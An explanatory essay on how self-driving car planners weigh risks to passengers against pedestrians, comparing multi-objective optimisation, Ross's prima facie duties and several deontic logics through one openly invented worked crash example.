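# Conflicting duties to passengers and pedestrians in self-driving cars, and how multi-objective optimisation tries to resolve them

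## The conflict between protecting passengers and protecting pedestrians

The people who design, approve and operate a self-driving car's software have a duty to protect both its passengers and the people outside it, especially pedestrians and cyclists, who have no bodywork around them. The same action usually protects both groups, since a car that slows down in good time is safer for everyone. But some manoeuvres reduce the danger to a pedestrian by increasing the danger to a passenger, and others do the reverse. Engineers treat the choice between such manoeuvres as a problem of multi-objective optimisation, which means choosing among options scored on several goals when no option is best on all of them. Moral philosophers have long studied much the same problem as one of conflicting duties.

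### How a planner distributes risk

The choice happens in the planner, the software that decides the car's path and speed. Cameras, radar and laser scanners detect what is around the car, and a prediction module estimates where each pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle will be over the next few seconds, often as a probability distribution. The planner then generates candidate trajectories (paths with a speed at each point), scores them, and passes the best one to the controls. This cycle repeats several times a second with new sensor readings. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into three layers: a route, a behaviour such as overtaking or staying behind, and a detailed motion. Conflicts between passengers and pedestrians arise mostly in the last two.

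Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that samples possible trajectories and calculates a separate risk value for each road user in each one. It then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, so that it still has options when none are good. From the best level available, it chooses the trajectory with the lowest cost, follows it for one time step, and plans again.

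Many planners have no separate terms for passengers and pedestrians. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) starts from a planner that minimises a weighted sum of four penalties: path length, lack of smoothness, closeness to obstacles, and use of areas that traffic rules prohibit. The planner in *CooperDrive* (2026) likewise shifts the path sideways by different amounts and weighs deviation from the original path against collision risk. The weights in these formulas still determine how the car treats passengers and pedestrians. Suppose that giving a cyclist a wide berth adds 3 points for length and lane-crossing and removes 2 points for closeness. With a weight of 1 on closeness, the car passes near the cyclist, because 3 is more than 2. With a weight of 2, the saving becomes 4 and the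 car swings wide. An engineer who chose that weight to stop the car hesitating in car parks has therefore also determined how much room it gives cyclists.

A planner built to minimise risk can still shift it onto other people. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compared two planners in 683 simulated traffic scenarios. The first minimised risk as measured from the car's side, and the second minimised the average of the car's risk and everyone else's. The second planner reduced every other road user's risk by between 8.4% and 22.3%, and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The first planner had no instruction to favour passengers, but it put more risk on others because it measured risk only from the car's side. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the simulated road users did not react to the car and the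 researchers set by hand how unsure those road users were about its next move.

Some newer systems replace the explicit formula with a neural network. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey of the field, describes learning both as the main planner and as an aid to prediction, sampling and cost tuning. Developers still have to score the network's output. *PIE* (2025), which presents a learned planner, uses a benchmark that gives zero to any trajectory that collides or leaves the drivable area, and scores the others on things like comfort. A path that hits a pedestrian therefore gets the same zero as a path that leaves the road to avoid one.

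### The two duties, and Ross on weighing them

The duty to passengers is to protect them from injury. Without a brake pedal, they have given up the means of protecting themselves, and whoever sold or offered the ride invited them to rely on the car. The duty to pedestrians is to avoid injuring people who never agreed to take part in the trip and may gain nothing from it. Both duties have legal and moral sources. Each is defined without reference to the other, and on most journeys the car can satisfy both.

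An obligation conflict is a situation in which either of two duties can be met, but not both. It requires at least two available options, each of which fulfils one duty at the expense of the other. If the brakes and steering fail at the same moment, there is no conflict, because nobody can fulfil the duty to spare the pedestrian.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) gave the standard treatment of such cases in *The Right and the Good*. He argued that we have prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them. He rejected both Kant's view that some duties allow no exceptions and the view that the only duty is to produce the most good. In his example, someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. They should break it, because relieving distress is more of a duty in those circumstances. The promise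 still has some force, so the person who broke it rightly feels some compunction and owes the friend some kind of amends. Applied to cars, this means that a justified swerve would still leave something owed to the injured passenger, such as compensation, even if everyone agreed that the swerve was right.

Ross thought some duties weigh more than others. In his view, the duty not to harm people is more binding than the duty to do them good. He also thought a trivial gain does not justify breaking a promise, so he would keep one that brought 1,000 units of good to one person even if breaking it would bring 1,001 to another. These rankings don't settle whether a car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian. The duty not to harm applies to both, since a car that drives its passenger into a wall harms the passenger. The passenger also has something like a promise of safe carriage, and Keeling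 (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, allows that a manufacturer might have such a special obligation to its passengers. But the passenger chose to travel by car, whereas the pedestrian did not choose to be near one. Ross's theory identifies these considerations but gives no method for adding them up.

This was deliberate. Ross wrote that "no general rules can, so far as I can see, be laid down" for estimating how stringent competing duties are, and he fell back on Aristotle's line that the decision rests with perception. John Rawls later complained that a theory which leaves the weighing unexplained is only half a conception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) recounts. Ross's answer is fair for human beings, who can look hard at the situation in front of them and form an opinion. It works much less well for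 a planner, because somebody must write down the weighing, or train it into a network, months before the pedestrian appears. If Ross is right that there are no general rules, any formula for the planner is at best an approximation to good judgement and will sometimes be wrong in cases its designers did not foresee.

*Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* combines W. D. Ross's theory with a logic of obligation that has more than two truth values, and applies the result, a "Deontic Machine", to self-driving cars.

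### Forced crashes and everyday driving

Public discussion of these conflicts usually starts from an unavoidable crash. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* (Robinson, Smyth and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which an oncoming human driver swerves into the self-driving car's lane, too late for braking to help. The car can hit the oncoming vehicle head-on, cross into the opposite lane and risk hitting a different vehicle, or turn towards the pavement and risk hitting a pedestrian.

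Far more often the conflict is small and nobody gets hurt. Keeling's example is a car approaching a crossing where a pedestrian near the kerb may step out. Braking hard for everyone near a kerb protects pedestrians, but it throws passengers forward and makes a rear-end collision more likely. Choosing a speed past a crowded pavement involves the same conflict, with passengers' time at stake as well as their comfort. Suryana and colleagues consider a car stuck behind a cyclist. It can follow slowly, which frustrates the passenger and is also bad for the cyclist if the car stays close behind for long. Or it can overtake, either by crossing into the oncoming lane or by leaving the cyclist a smaller gap.

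Each of these choices moves a tiny amount of risk from one person to another, but these amounts add up over many repetitions. If passing cyclists half a metre closer added one chance in ten million of a serious injury to each pass, a fleet making 100 million passes a year would seriously injure ten more cyclists a year. The philosopher Himmelreich concludes in *Smithsonian* magazine that the hard questions come from mundane situations such as crosswalks, and that extreme ones are a distraction.

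The engineer Noah Goodall made the best-known case for treating these conflicts as risk management. In 2014, in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, he pointed out that a car may have to choose whether to expose its passengers to a small risk to spare other road users an equal or greater one. His *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020, first published in a journal in 2016) criticises the trolley problem, Philippa Foot's thought experiment about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The trolley problem offers two options with certain outcomes, whereas a car faces uncertain outcomes and usually has more than two options. Goodall imagines a car that estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 98% chance that its blind spot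 is clear. The chance that a pedestrian is there and runs out is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the chance of another vehicle in the blind spot is 0.02. To decide whether to change lanes, the planner must multiply each chance by how bad the resulting crash would be. A large part of the method's appeal is that it works both for deciding how much room to leave a cyclist and for emergencies. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, an expert group of the European Commission also takes this approach and regards dilemmas as a limit case of risk management.

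Describing the dilemma in terms of risks instead of certain outcomes seems to change people's answers as well as the calculation. In Krügel's research on a "continuous trolley problem", which described it this way, participants were willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users. If this holds outside the laboratory, the worry that nobody will buy a car that might sacrifice them comes partly from asking people about certain death.

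Keeling replies that risk management still needs trolley cases. He argues that they can be informative even if real cars never meet one, just as the ideal gas law is informative about real gases although no real gas is ideal. His second point matters more for a planner, which chooses under risk by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value. Someone has to decide those values, including whether killing is worse than letting die and whether it matters who caused the danger. Simplified cases with certain outcomes help with these decisions because they hold the probabilities fixed. Keeling does not recommend using them as input to crash software, which would require the car to know things it cannot know. Goodall accepts that trolley cases are useful for testing how a strategy handles edge cases. Both can be right, because the planner needs probabilities, but calculating them does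 not settle the values.

Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* uses an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If one forced choice arose every 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year. This rate is hypothetical, but it shows how rare such choices would have to be before designers could ignore them.

A more practical objection is that the car should simply stop. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* claims that vehicle dynamics remove these dilemmas, because the best emergency stop is always the best response. This is very plausible at low speed. The following distances assume a dry road with enough grip to slow the car, or push it sideways, at 7 metres per second squared, and ignore the time the brakes and steering need to respond. At 30 km/h the car needs about 5 metres to stop and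 just over 6 to move two metres sideways, so braking is better. At 50 km/h it needs nearly 14 metres to stop but only about 10.5 to move aside, so swerving would avoid a pedestrian 12 metres ahead whom braking alone would hit. Always braking is also a policy, as Robinson and colleagues point out, and its designers would have to defend it if the car hit a child in the road when it could have struck a wall.

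### The worked case

The following sections use one emergency of this kind to compare the methods. A car with one passenger is travelling along a two-lane street when a pedestrian steps out in front of it, too close for the car to stop in time. The oncoming lane is empty, with a wall on its far side, and there is a traffic island in the middle of the road a little further ahead. The car has three possible manoeuvres, and it brakes in all of them.

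| Manoeuvre | What the car does | Risk of serious injury to the pedestrian | Risk of serious injury to the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Brakes in its own lane | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Swerve | Brakes and crosses the empty oncoming lane into the wall | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Partial swerve | Brakes, turns part of the way and strikes the traffic island | 0.14 | 0.13 |

This example is invented, and its risks are exaggerated to make the differences between them easy to see. In ordinary driving they would be thousands of times smaller. A risk of 0.30 means that the manoeuvre would seriously injure about 30 pedestrians in 100 such emergencies. Each figure combines the chance of a collision with the harm it would do to the passenger or pedestrian.

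No row is best for both people. "Brake" is safest for the passenger and most dangerous for the pedestrian, "swerve" is the reverse, and "partial swerve" falls between them on both counts. If each duty requires the lowest available risk for the person it protects, this is an obligation conflict in the sense defined above, because the car can meet its duty to the passenger only by braking and its duty to the pedestrian only by swerving.

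All three options are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Moving from any row of the table to another makes one person safer and the other less safe. Suppose there were a fourth option, in which the car sounds its horn and keeps its speed, with risks of 0.60 for the pedestrian and 0.01 for the passenger. "Brake" has the same risk for the passenger and a lower one for the pedestrian, so a planner can discard the fourth option without deciding whose safety matters more. Pareto optimality can't settle the choice among the other three. Somebody has to decide how much extra risk to the passenger is acceptable for a given reduction in the pedestrian's risk. Going from "brake" to "swerve", for example, raises the passenger's risk by 0.19 and lowers the pedestrian's by 0.28.

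## Where standard deontic logic breaks down

Ross left the weighing of duties to judgement, but a designer who wants to put duties into software needs at least an exact way to state them. The obvious candidate is deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic (SDL), is a tidied-up version of one that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. SDL can state the duties to the passenger and the pedestrian precisely, but it runs into problems when the car cannot fulfil both.

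### Obligations and ideal worlds

SDL adds a symbol, O, to the ordinary logic of "not", "and" and "if". Op means "it ought to be that p", where p is any statement that is true or false. Pp ("p is permitted") is shorthand for "not-p isn't obligatory", and Fp ("p is forbidden") is shorthand for "not-p is obligatory".

The meaning of O comes from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), some worlds are acceptable, or ideal, from the standpoint of our own because everything obligatory here happens there. Op is true if p holds in all ideal worlds, and Pp is true if p holds in at least one. So stopping at a red light is obligatory if the car stops in every ideal world. Playing the radio is optional if the radio is on in some ideal worlds and off in others.

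SDL has two main axioms, K and D (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017, *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*). Under K, if it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to hold, then q ought to hold. Under D, if p is obligatory, then not-p isn't, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. In terms of possible worlds, D requires that there is always at least one ideal world. If p and not-p were both obligatory, both would have to hold in that world, which is impossible.

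Standard deontic logic also includes the principles of aggregation and inheritance. Aggregation combines two obligations into one, so Op and Oq together imply O(p and q). Inheritance extends an obligation to anything that fulfilling it logically entails, so if the car ought to stop before the crossing, it ought to stop.

### From two duties to a contradiction

Let p be "the car keeps the passenger safe" and q be "the car keeps the pedestrian safe". When the car's duties to both conflict, a contradiction follows in five steps.

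1. The car has a duty to the passenger: Op.
2. It has a duty to the pedestrian: Oq.
3. By aggregation, it ought to keep both safe: O(p and q).
4. By the time the car must act, it is a settled fact that p and q cannot both hold. This is true in every world still open to the car, including every ideal one, so O(not both p and q).
5. Steps 3 and 4 make the same thing obligatory and forbidden, which contradicts D.

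Step 4 holds only if the ideal worlds exclude those in which the pedestrian stayed on the kerb. Otherwise, both people would be safe in every ideal world and the two duties would not conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* notes the same gap in a similar derivation. "Necessary" in SDL usually means logically necessary, so the derivation has to use physical necessity instead for "cannot do both" to have any effect. The entry also reports the philosopher Ruth Marcus's suggestion that a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. The car's two duties are consistent by that standard, but this doesn't help a planner, which has to choose among the manoeuvres that remain once the pedestrian is in the road.

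Dropping D does not help, because aggregating steps 3 and 4 still gives an obligation to bring about a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so by inheritance every statement becomes obligatory, including that the car brakes, that it doesn't brake, and even that it plays the radio. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this deontic explosion in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*. In terms of worlds, there are no ideal worlds, so every statement is trivially true in all of them. Nothing is permitted either, since a permission needs at least one ideal world. For a planner using this logic, every manoeuvre would be both required and forbidden.

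Glavaničová and Pascucci (2020), in *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts*, use a self-driving car that must harm either passengers or pedestrians as an example of such a conflict. In their view, if a program for the car produces incompatible instructions in a test, an engineer should first point out the inconsistency, even without knowing how to fix it. Standard deontic logic (SDL) does expose the inconsistency, but it also allows any obligation to be derived from it, including an obligation to run red lights. Glavaničová and Pascucci therefore want a logic that keeps the conflict visible without making everything obligatory.

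A defender of SDL can reply that O stands for the verdict a person reaches after taking everything into account, rather than for one of Ross's prima facie duties. In that case Op and Oq were never both true, and D is right, because a verdict that requires and forbids the same act is useless. This is probably the best way to read O, but it means that SDL applies only after somebody has weighed the two duties, which is the step the designer needed help with.

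### Moving the safety threshold

Whether the car faces a conflict depends on the threshold for "safe". In the worked case, a person might count as safe if their risk of serious injury is at most 0.15. Braking then leaves the pedestrian unsafe, at 0.30, and the full swerve leaves the passenger unsafe, at 0.20. The partial swerve gives the pedestrian a risk of 0.14 and the passenger 0.13. It is the only option that meets both duties, so SDL makes it obligatory. With a threshold of 0.10, the partial swerve meets neither duty and the contradiction returns.

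| "Safe" means a risk of at most | Manoeuvres that meet both duties | Result in SDL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Brake, swerve, partial swerve | All three are permitted |
| 0.20 | Swerve, partial swerve | Either is permitted, and "brake" is forbidden |
| 0.15 | Partial swerve | The partial swerve is obligatory |
| 0.10 | None | Contradiction |

The risks are the same in every row. The result changes from a clear instruction to a contradiction when the threshold falls just below 0.14, and the logic gives no reason to set the threshold above or below that figure. A designer could remove the contradiction by raising the threshold to 0.30, but then a pedestrian with a 0.30 risk of serious injury would count as safe.

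Another way to avoid the contradiction is to weaken the duties. People who deny that real moral dilemmas exist often say that someone who can save only one of two drowning swimmers has a single duty, to save one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dilemmas regards this as quite natural. The car's duty would then be to keep at least one of the two people safe. At a threshold of 0.10 this removes the contradiction, since braking protects the passenger and swerving protects the pedestrian. But it doesn't settle which person to protect, and it forbids the partial swerve, which narrowly misses both limits. Many people would think the partial swerve at least worth considering.

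### Degrees, chances and rank

At a threshold of 0.10, braking exceeds the pedestrian's limit by 0.20. The full swerve exceeds the passenger's limit by 0.10, and the partial swerve exceeds the two limits by 0.04 and 0.03. The partial swerve is the worst option if we count broken duties, because it breaks two, but the best if we add up the excesses. SDL can't express either comparison. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that it sorts worlds only into ideal and non-ideal, whereas many situations call for a trade-off between violations.

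Logicians have tried giving SDL a complete ranking of worlds from best to worst, with "obligatory" meaning "true in all the best ones". According to *Deontic Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this produces exactly the same logic. The obligation operator O depends only on the top of the ranking, so the difference between a slightly bad world and a terrible one never affects an obligation. Using the rest of the ranking requires a new operator.

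SDL does just as badly when outcomes are uncertain. The philosopher John Horty gives the example of someone who has five dollars and can either keep it or gamble it, ending up with ten dollars or nothing. In the best outcome the person gambles and wins, so SDL implies that it ought to be that they gamble, whatever the odds. The problem is worse for the car, where the option of sounding the horn and keeping speed carries a 0.60 risk to the pedestrian. If the best outcome is that nobody is hurt and the passenger arrives on time, and only keeping speed gets the passenger there on time, then SDL implies that the car ought to keep its speed.

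Horty's solution was to rank actions instead of outcomes. One action ranks above another if every outcome it might have is at least as good as every outcome the other might have, and the reverse isn't true. This removes the duty to gamble, but in the worked case it leaves all three manoeuvres unranked, because each might end with nobody hurt or with a serious injury. The manoeuvres differ in how likely these outcomes are. Defining "safe" as a risk of at most 0.15 brings in a probability, but only inside the statement p, which the logic still treats as either true or false.

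The third gap is that SDL cannot rank duties. It has only one obligation operator, O, and no formula for expressing that the duty to the pedestrian outweighs the duty to the passenger. Glavaničová and Pascucci conclude that when a single set of norms produces both duties, as in the car's case, someone has to revise the norms or add a rule for internal conflicts, such as a preference among particular norms. SDL cannot express such a preference.

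### Can SDL change its priorities?

Even SDL can express dynamic prioritisation, which means letting the situation decide which of two duties comes first. The objection that deontic logic cannot do this for self-driving cars is therefore false, taken literally. A designer can write two rules: if c, then q is obligatory; if not c, then p is obligatory. Let c be "braking would leave the pedestrian with a risk above 0.25", and keep the safety threshold at 0.10. In the worked case c is true, so only the duty to the pedestrian applies and the car ought to swerve. If braking left the pedestrian with a risk of 0.20 instead, c would be false, only the duty to the passenger would apply, and the car ought to brake. No contradiction arises, because the two duties never apply together.

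The weakness appears when the passenger's risk changes. Suppose there is a river behind the wall, and swerving now gives the passenger a risk of 0.90 instead of 0.20. The car still ought to swerve, because c is still true and the derivation never used the passenger's risk. If the designer compared the two people's risks at all, it was before writing c, and SDL could use only the result.

The designer could instead define c as "swerving would reduce the pedestrian's risk by more than it would raise the passenger's". The switch would then respond correctly to the river. But separate software would have to calculate whether c is true, and that software would be doing the prioritising. SDL would supply only the last step, from "c is true" to "protect the pedestrian".

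The alternative is to list the situations one by one. This is possible in principle, because a computer stores numbers to a limited precision and so can distinguish only finitely many situations, but the list would be impractically long. Ten features of a scene, such as the car's speed, the grip of the road and the distance to the wall, with only five levels each, make 5^10 combinations, or nearly ten million. Five levels are also crude, so two almost identical emergencies on either side of a boundary between levels could get opposite instructions.

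SDL also handles exceptions badly, because a rule that holds whenever c is true still holds when c is true and there is a river. If the designer adds "if there is a river behind the wall, p is obligatory", both rules apply in the river case and the contradiction returns. The designer can fix this only by rewriting the first rule as "if c and there is no river", and must do the same for every later exception. Ranking the duties doesn't settle what the car should do when a duty conflicts with itself, as when the car can avoid either of two pedestrians but not both.

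### Duties that depend on a condition

The switch also relies on conditional duties, which SDL handles badly. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them, and in fact he doesn't go. A version for cars might run as follows:

1. The car ought not to hit the pedestrian.
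2. It ought to be that, if the car doesn't hit the pedestrian, it doesn't call an ambulance.
3. If the car hits the pedestrian, it ought to call an ambulance.
4. The car hits the pedestrian.

All four could be true together, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In SDL, however, the first two imply that the car ought not to call an ambulance, and the last two imply that it ought to, which contradicts D. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives a similar conflict about whether to apologise, and concludes that the fault must lie in the translation, in SDL or in our intuitions.

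SDL can express a conditional duty in two ways. O can apply to the whole conditional, as in sentence 2, or only to its second half, as in sentence 3. Applying O to the whole of sentence 3 removes the contradiction, but then sentence 3 follows from sentence 1. In every ideal world, the car hits nobody, so "if it hits the pedestrian, it calls an ambulance" is trivially true, and so is "if it hits the pedestrian, it drives away". Applying O only to the second half of sentence 2 makes that sentence follow from sentence 4, because SDL counts a conditional as true whenever its first half is false.

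A designer's emergency rules have the same problem. If O applies only to the second half of the conditional, "if c, protect the pedestrian" and "if c, don't protect the pedestrian" are both true whenever c is false, which is nearly always. If O applies to the whole conditional, every emergency rule follows from the duty to avoid emergencies. So an assessor who used SDL to inspect the rules before any emergency couldn't tell good ones from bad ones.

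Pigozzi and van der Torre show that adding "necessarily" in front of conditionals of the second kind makes the four sentences consistent and independent again. But the resulting ideal is odd, because once the car has hit someone, the ideal worlds are those in which it hit nobody and still calls an ambulance.

Most logicians now accept that SDL cannot represent sentences like the third, and many replacements exist. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) offers solutions to this and several other paradoxes using answer set programming, a way of stating a problem as rules for a solver. But replacements can have their own faults. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) identifies a limited form of explosion in Carmo and Jones's 2022 system for conditional obligation. In that system, if a student doesn't get the top grade, any other passing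 grade is acceptable. A planner with the same flaw would treat all tolerable manoeuvres as equally good once the best one became unavailable.

### Duties that change over time

Some systems keep the basics of SDL but let obligations change over time. In *Detecting Deontic Conflicts in Dynamic Settings*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen argue that SDL yields conflicts where there are none because it evaluates duties at a single instant. In their example, some co-authors must submit a paper by Sunday and meet friends at the pub on Saturday or Sunday, but they can't do both at once. The two duties are contradictory in SDL, although the co-authors can go to the pub on Saturday and submit on Sunday.

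Their system distinguishes duties to do something at some point in a period from duties to keep something true throughout it. A duty of the first kind conflicts with an incompatible duty of the second kind only if the second duty's period covers the whole of the first's. This suits everyday driving well. A car that must always leave a cyclist a wide gap, and must get past at some point, has no conflict if the oncoming lane clears in time. The distinction doesn't help in the worked case, where the car has to protect both people during the same second or two. The system also doesn't set priorities. The designer has to supply a function called Force that lists the duties that apply at each moment, which is the same hand-written switch with times added.

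*Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025, revised March 2026) extends SDL with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Each moment has its own set of ideal worlds, so obligations can change over time. But Priya and Rao also require at least one ideal world at every moment, which is axiom D again, so two duties that clash at the same moment still produce a contradiction.

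Priya and Rao tested the system on data from a loan-approval model and from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. For each they wrote five ethical requirements, such as not basing decisions on sensitive attributes, and used an automated solver to check recorded decisions against them. The loan model failed two of the five and COMPAS failed three. This is some evidence that such a logic can help audit past decisions, but very little evidence about how it would handle a conflict, since the test did not involve a choice between duties. Speed could also be a problem, because a planner has only a fraction of a second, and Priya and Rao note that the worst-case computation needed to check rules in the more expressive logics of this kind can grow exponentially. They leave to future work how to resolve dilemmas and rank actions when duties conflict.

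## Deontic logics that rank duties

Since the 1970s, logicians have been designing alternatives to SDL that can handle conflicting duties. Some only prevent a conflict from making everything obligatory. Others let a designer rank the duties, and a few allow the ranking to depend on the situation. Those few are counterexamples to the claim that deontic logic cannot express changing priorities.

### Keeping both duties

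The smallest repair is to drop aggregation, the rule that combines two obligations into one. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1973 that duties can really conflict and that a logic should allow for this. Brian Chellas later designed a very weak system that does so, called minimal deontic logic. Engesser and Ciabattoni explain in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) that it replaces the single set of ideal worlds with a list of sets of worlds. A statement is obligatory if the set of worlds where it holds is on the list. The list can include the set of worlds where the passenger is safe and the set where the pedestrian is safe without including their overlap. It can never include the empty set, so nothing impossible is obligatory.

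Suppose "safe" again means a risk of at most 0.10 in the worked case. Only "brake" keeps the passenger's risk within that limit, and only "swerve" keeps the pedestrian's risk within it. In Chellas's logic the car therefore ought to brake in its lane, ought to swerve, and ought not to make the partial swerve, which violates both duties. This describes the conflict accurately without creating a duty to run red lights. But a planner can follow only one of the instructions to brake and to swerve, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either.

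Giving up aggregation completely also blocks some inferences that people need. Wright's *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* repeats a standard example in which Smith ought to fight in the war or perform alternative service, and ought not to fight, so he ought to perform alternative service. That conclusion depends on combining the two obligations. The logician Lou Goble studied systems that combine obligations only if they pass a check, such as whether both can be fulfilled together. Smith's obligations pass this check and the car's two duties fail it, which seems right in both cases.

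Another repair is to use a logic in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither. "Braking is obligatory" and "braking is forbidden" can then both hold without implying every other statement. Piotr Kulicki and colleagues used such a logic in *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* for a "Deontic Machine" meant both to control a car and to assess what it did. Wright worries that most many-valued logics lose the inference about Smith, because they don't allow the step from "f or a" and "not f" to "a". A planner constantly needs that step, for example to infer "swerve" from "brake or swerve" and "don't brake". An extra truth value also only records a conflict, so somebody still has to rank the duties, which Ross left to judgement.

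### Defaults with priorities

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, deals with rules that have exceptions. Unlike in ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises may no longer follow when new ones are added. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, take an example from Plato's *Republic*: people ought to return what they borrow, but not if it is a weapon and its owner has since gone mad.

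A default rule has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. If the prerequisite holds and nothing known contradicts the justification, the reasoner may draw the conclusion. Applying the rules until no more apply produces a set of conclusions called an extension. Different orders of application can produce different extensions. In the worked case, one default might be "if there is a passenger, keep the passenger safe", and another "if there is a pedestrian in the car's path, keep the pedestrian safe". With the threshold at 0.10, whichever rule the reasoner applies first blocks the other, so there are two extensions, one in which the car brakes and one in which it swerves. John Horty showed in 1994 that van Fraassen's approach can be rewritten using default rules.

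Horty then added priorities among the defaults. If the pedestrian rule ranks above the passenger rule, only the extension with the swerve remains. The priority makes no difference when both rules can apply together. At a threshold of 0.15, for example, the partial swerve satisfies both rules, so the car makes it whichever rule ranks higher.

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), Horty also let the priorities be conclusions of default rules. A designer could then write:

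1. If there is a passenger, keep the passenger safe.
2. If there is a pedestrian in the car's path, keep the pedestrian safe.
3. If there is a pedestrian in the car's path, rule 2 outranks rule 1.
4. If protecting the pedestrian would give the passenger a risk above 0.50, rule 1 outranks rule 2.
5. Rule 4 outranks rule 3.

In the worked case, swerving gives the passenger a risk of 0.20, so rule 4 doesn't apply. Rule 3 puts the pedestrian first, so the car swerves. If there is a river behind the wall and the passenger's risk is 0.90, rules 3 and 4 both apply and contradict each other. Rule 5 gives rule 4 priority, so the car brakes. The designer can add rules 4 and 5 without changing the others, whereas in SDL the designer had to rewrite the original rule to allow for the river. This makes a long list of exceptions much easier to maintain.

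Here the logic itself prioritises dynamically, which refutes the general form of the objection. But as with the conditional rules in SDL, the designer chose the cut-off, and other software has to estimate the passenger's risk. The designer could add rules about when rule 5 holds, but the chain of rules must eventually end in a priority that the designer simply asserts.

Norms can also be ranked by when they were stated. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) presents the Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus, which processes a continuous stream of norms to determine which ones a person currently holds. Suppose someone says "you must help cook on Monday" and later "you cannot help cook in the morning". Under the calculus, helping on Monday morning is forbidden, because the later statement overrides the earlier one where they directly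 conflict. The calculus also identifies some apparent conflicts that need no resolution. For example, cooking can be obligatory while helping to cook is optional, because there are other ways to cook.

Following the latest instruction would suit a car that receives temporary ones, such as a new speed limit or a road closure. It helps much less with the worked case. Olson and colleagues define a conflict as two norms with inconsistent verdicts on the same behaviour or overlapping behaviours. "Keep the passenger safe" and "keep the pedestrian safe" are both obligations, and they conflict only because of where the wall and the pedestrian are. A designer could make them fit the definition by restating them as "brake in your lane" and "do not brake in your lane". The calculus would then follow whichever came last, but the order in which an engineer entered two permanent duties is no reason to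 prefer one.

### Ranking the worlds and changing the ranking

Preference-based logics use the whole ranking of worlds, not just the top, to define a conditional operator, O(B/A), which means "if A, it ought to be that B". O(B/A) is true if B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. This solves the problem of the car that hits someone and ought then to call an ambulance. Among the worlds where the collision has happened, those with an ambulance call are better than those without one, even though none is ideal.

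For the worked case, a designer might rank worlds where both people are safe first, followed by those where only the pedestrian is safe, those where only the passenger is safe, and those where neither is. Once the pedestrian is in the road, no worlds remain where both are safe at a threshold of 0.10. In the best remaining worlds the car swerves, so it ought to swerve. If a lorry then appears in the oncoming lane and rules out swerving, the car ought to brake. The planner has an instruction at every stage, but only because the designer ranked the pedestrian's safety above the passenger's.

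Horty objected that these logics handle exceptions badly. Parent (2026) retells his example in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. Nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds overall, but everybody does in the best worlds with asparagus. It follows that the best worlds overall contain no asparagus, so you ought not to be served any. By the same reasoning, if a car ought not to cross the centre line, but ought to when a police officer waves it across, then it ought to be that no officer ever waves it across.

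Parent's remedy separates how good a world is from how normal it is, and changes the way the logic counts violations. A world no longer counts as breaking a general duty if it complies with a more specific duty that overrides it. So a world where the officer waves and the car crosses is as good as one where there is no officer and the car stays in its lane. One duty overrides another if three conditions hold:

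- The two duties cannot both be fulfilled, given the hard facts.
- The overriding duty applies in a strictly narrower set of circumstances.
- The general duty could still be fulfilled in those circumstances.

The last condition prevents a fallback duty from cancelling the original one. For example, the original duty might be "do not hit a pedestrian" and the fallback "if you hit one, do it at the lowest possible speed". A car that hits someone at the lowest possible speed has met the fallback duty but still broken the original one, and an assessor would want the record to show this.

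Under Parent's conditions, neither duty in the worked case overrides the other, because neither applies in narrower circumstances than the other. One applies because there is a passenger, and the other because there is a pedestrian in the way.

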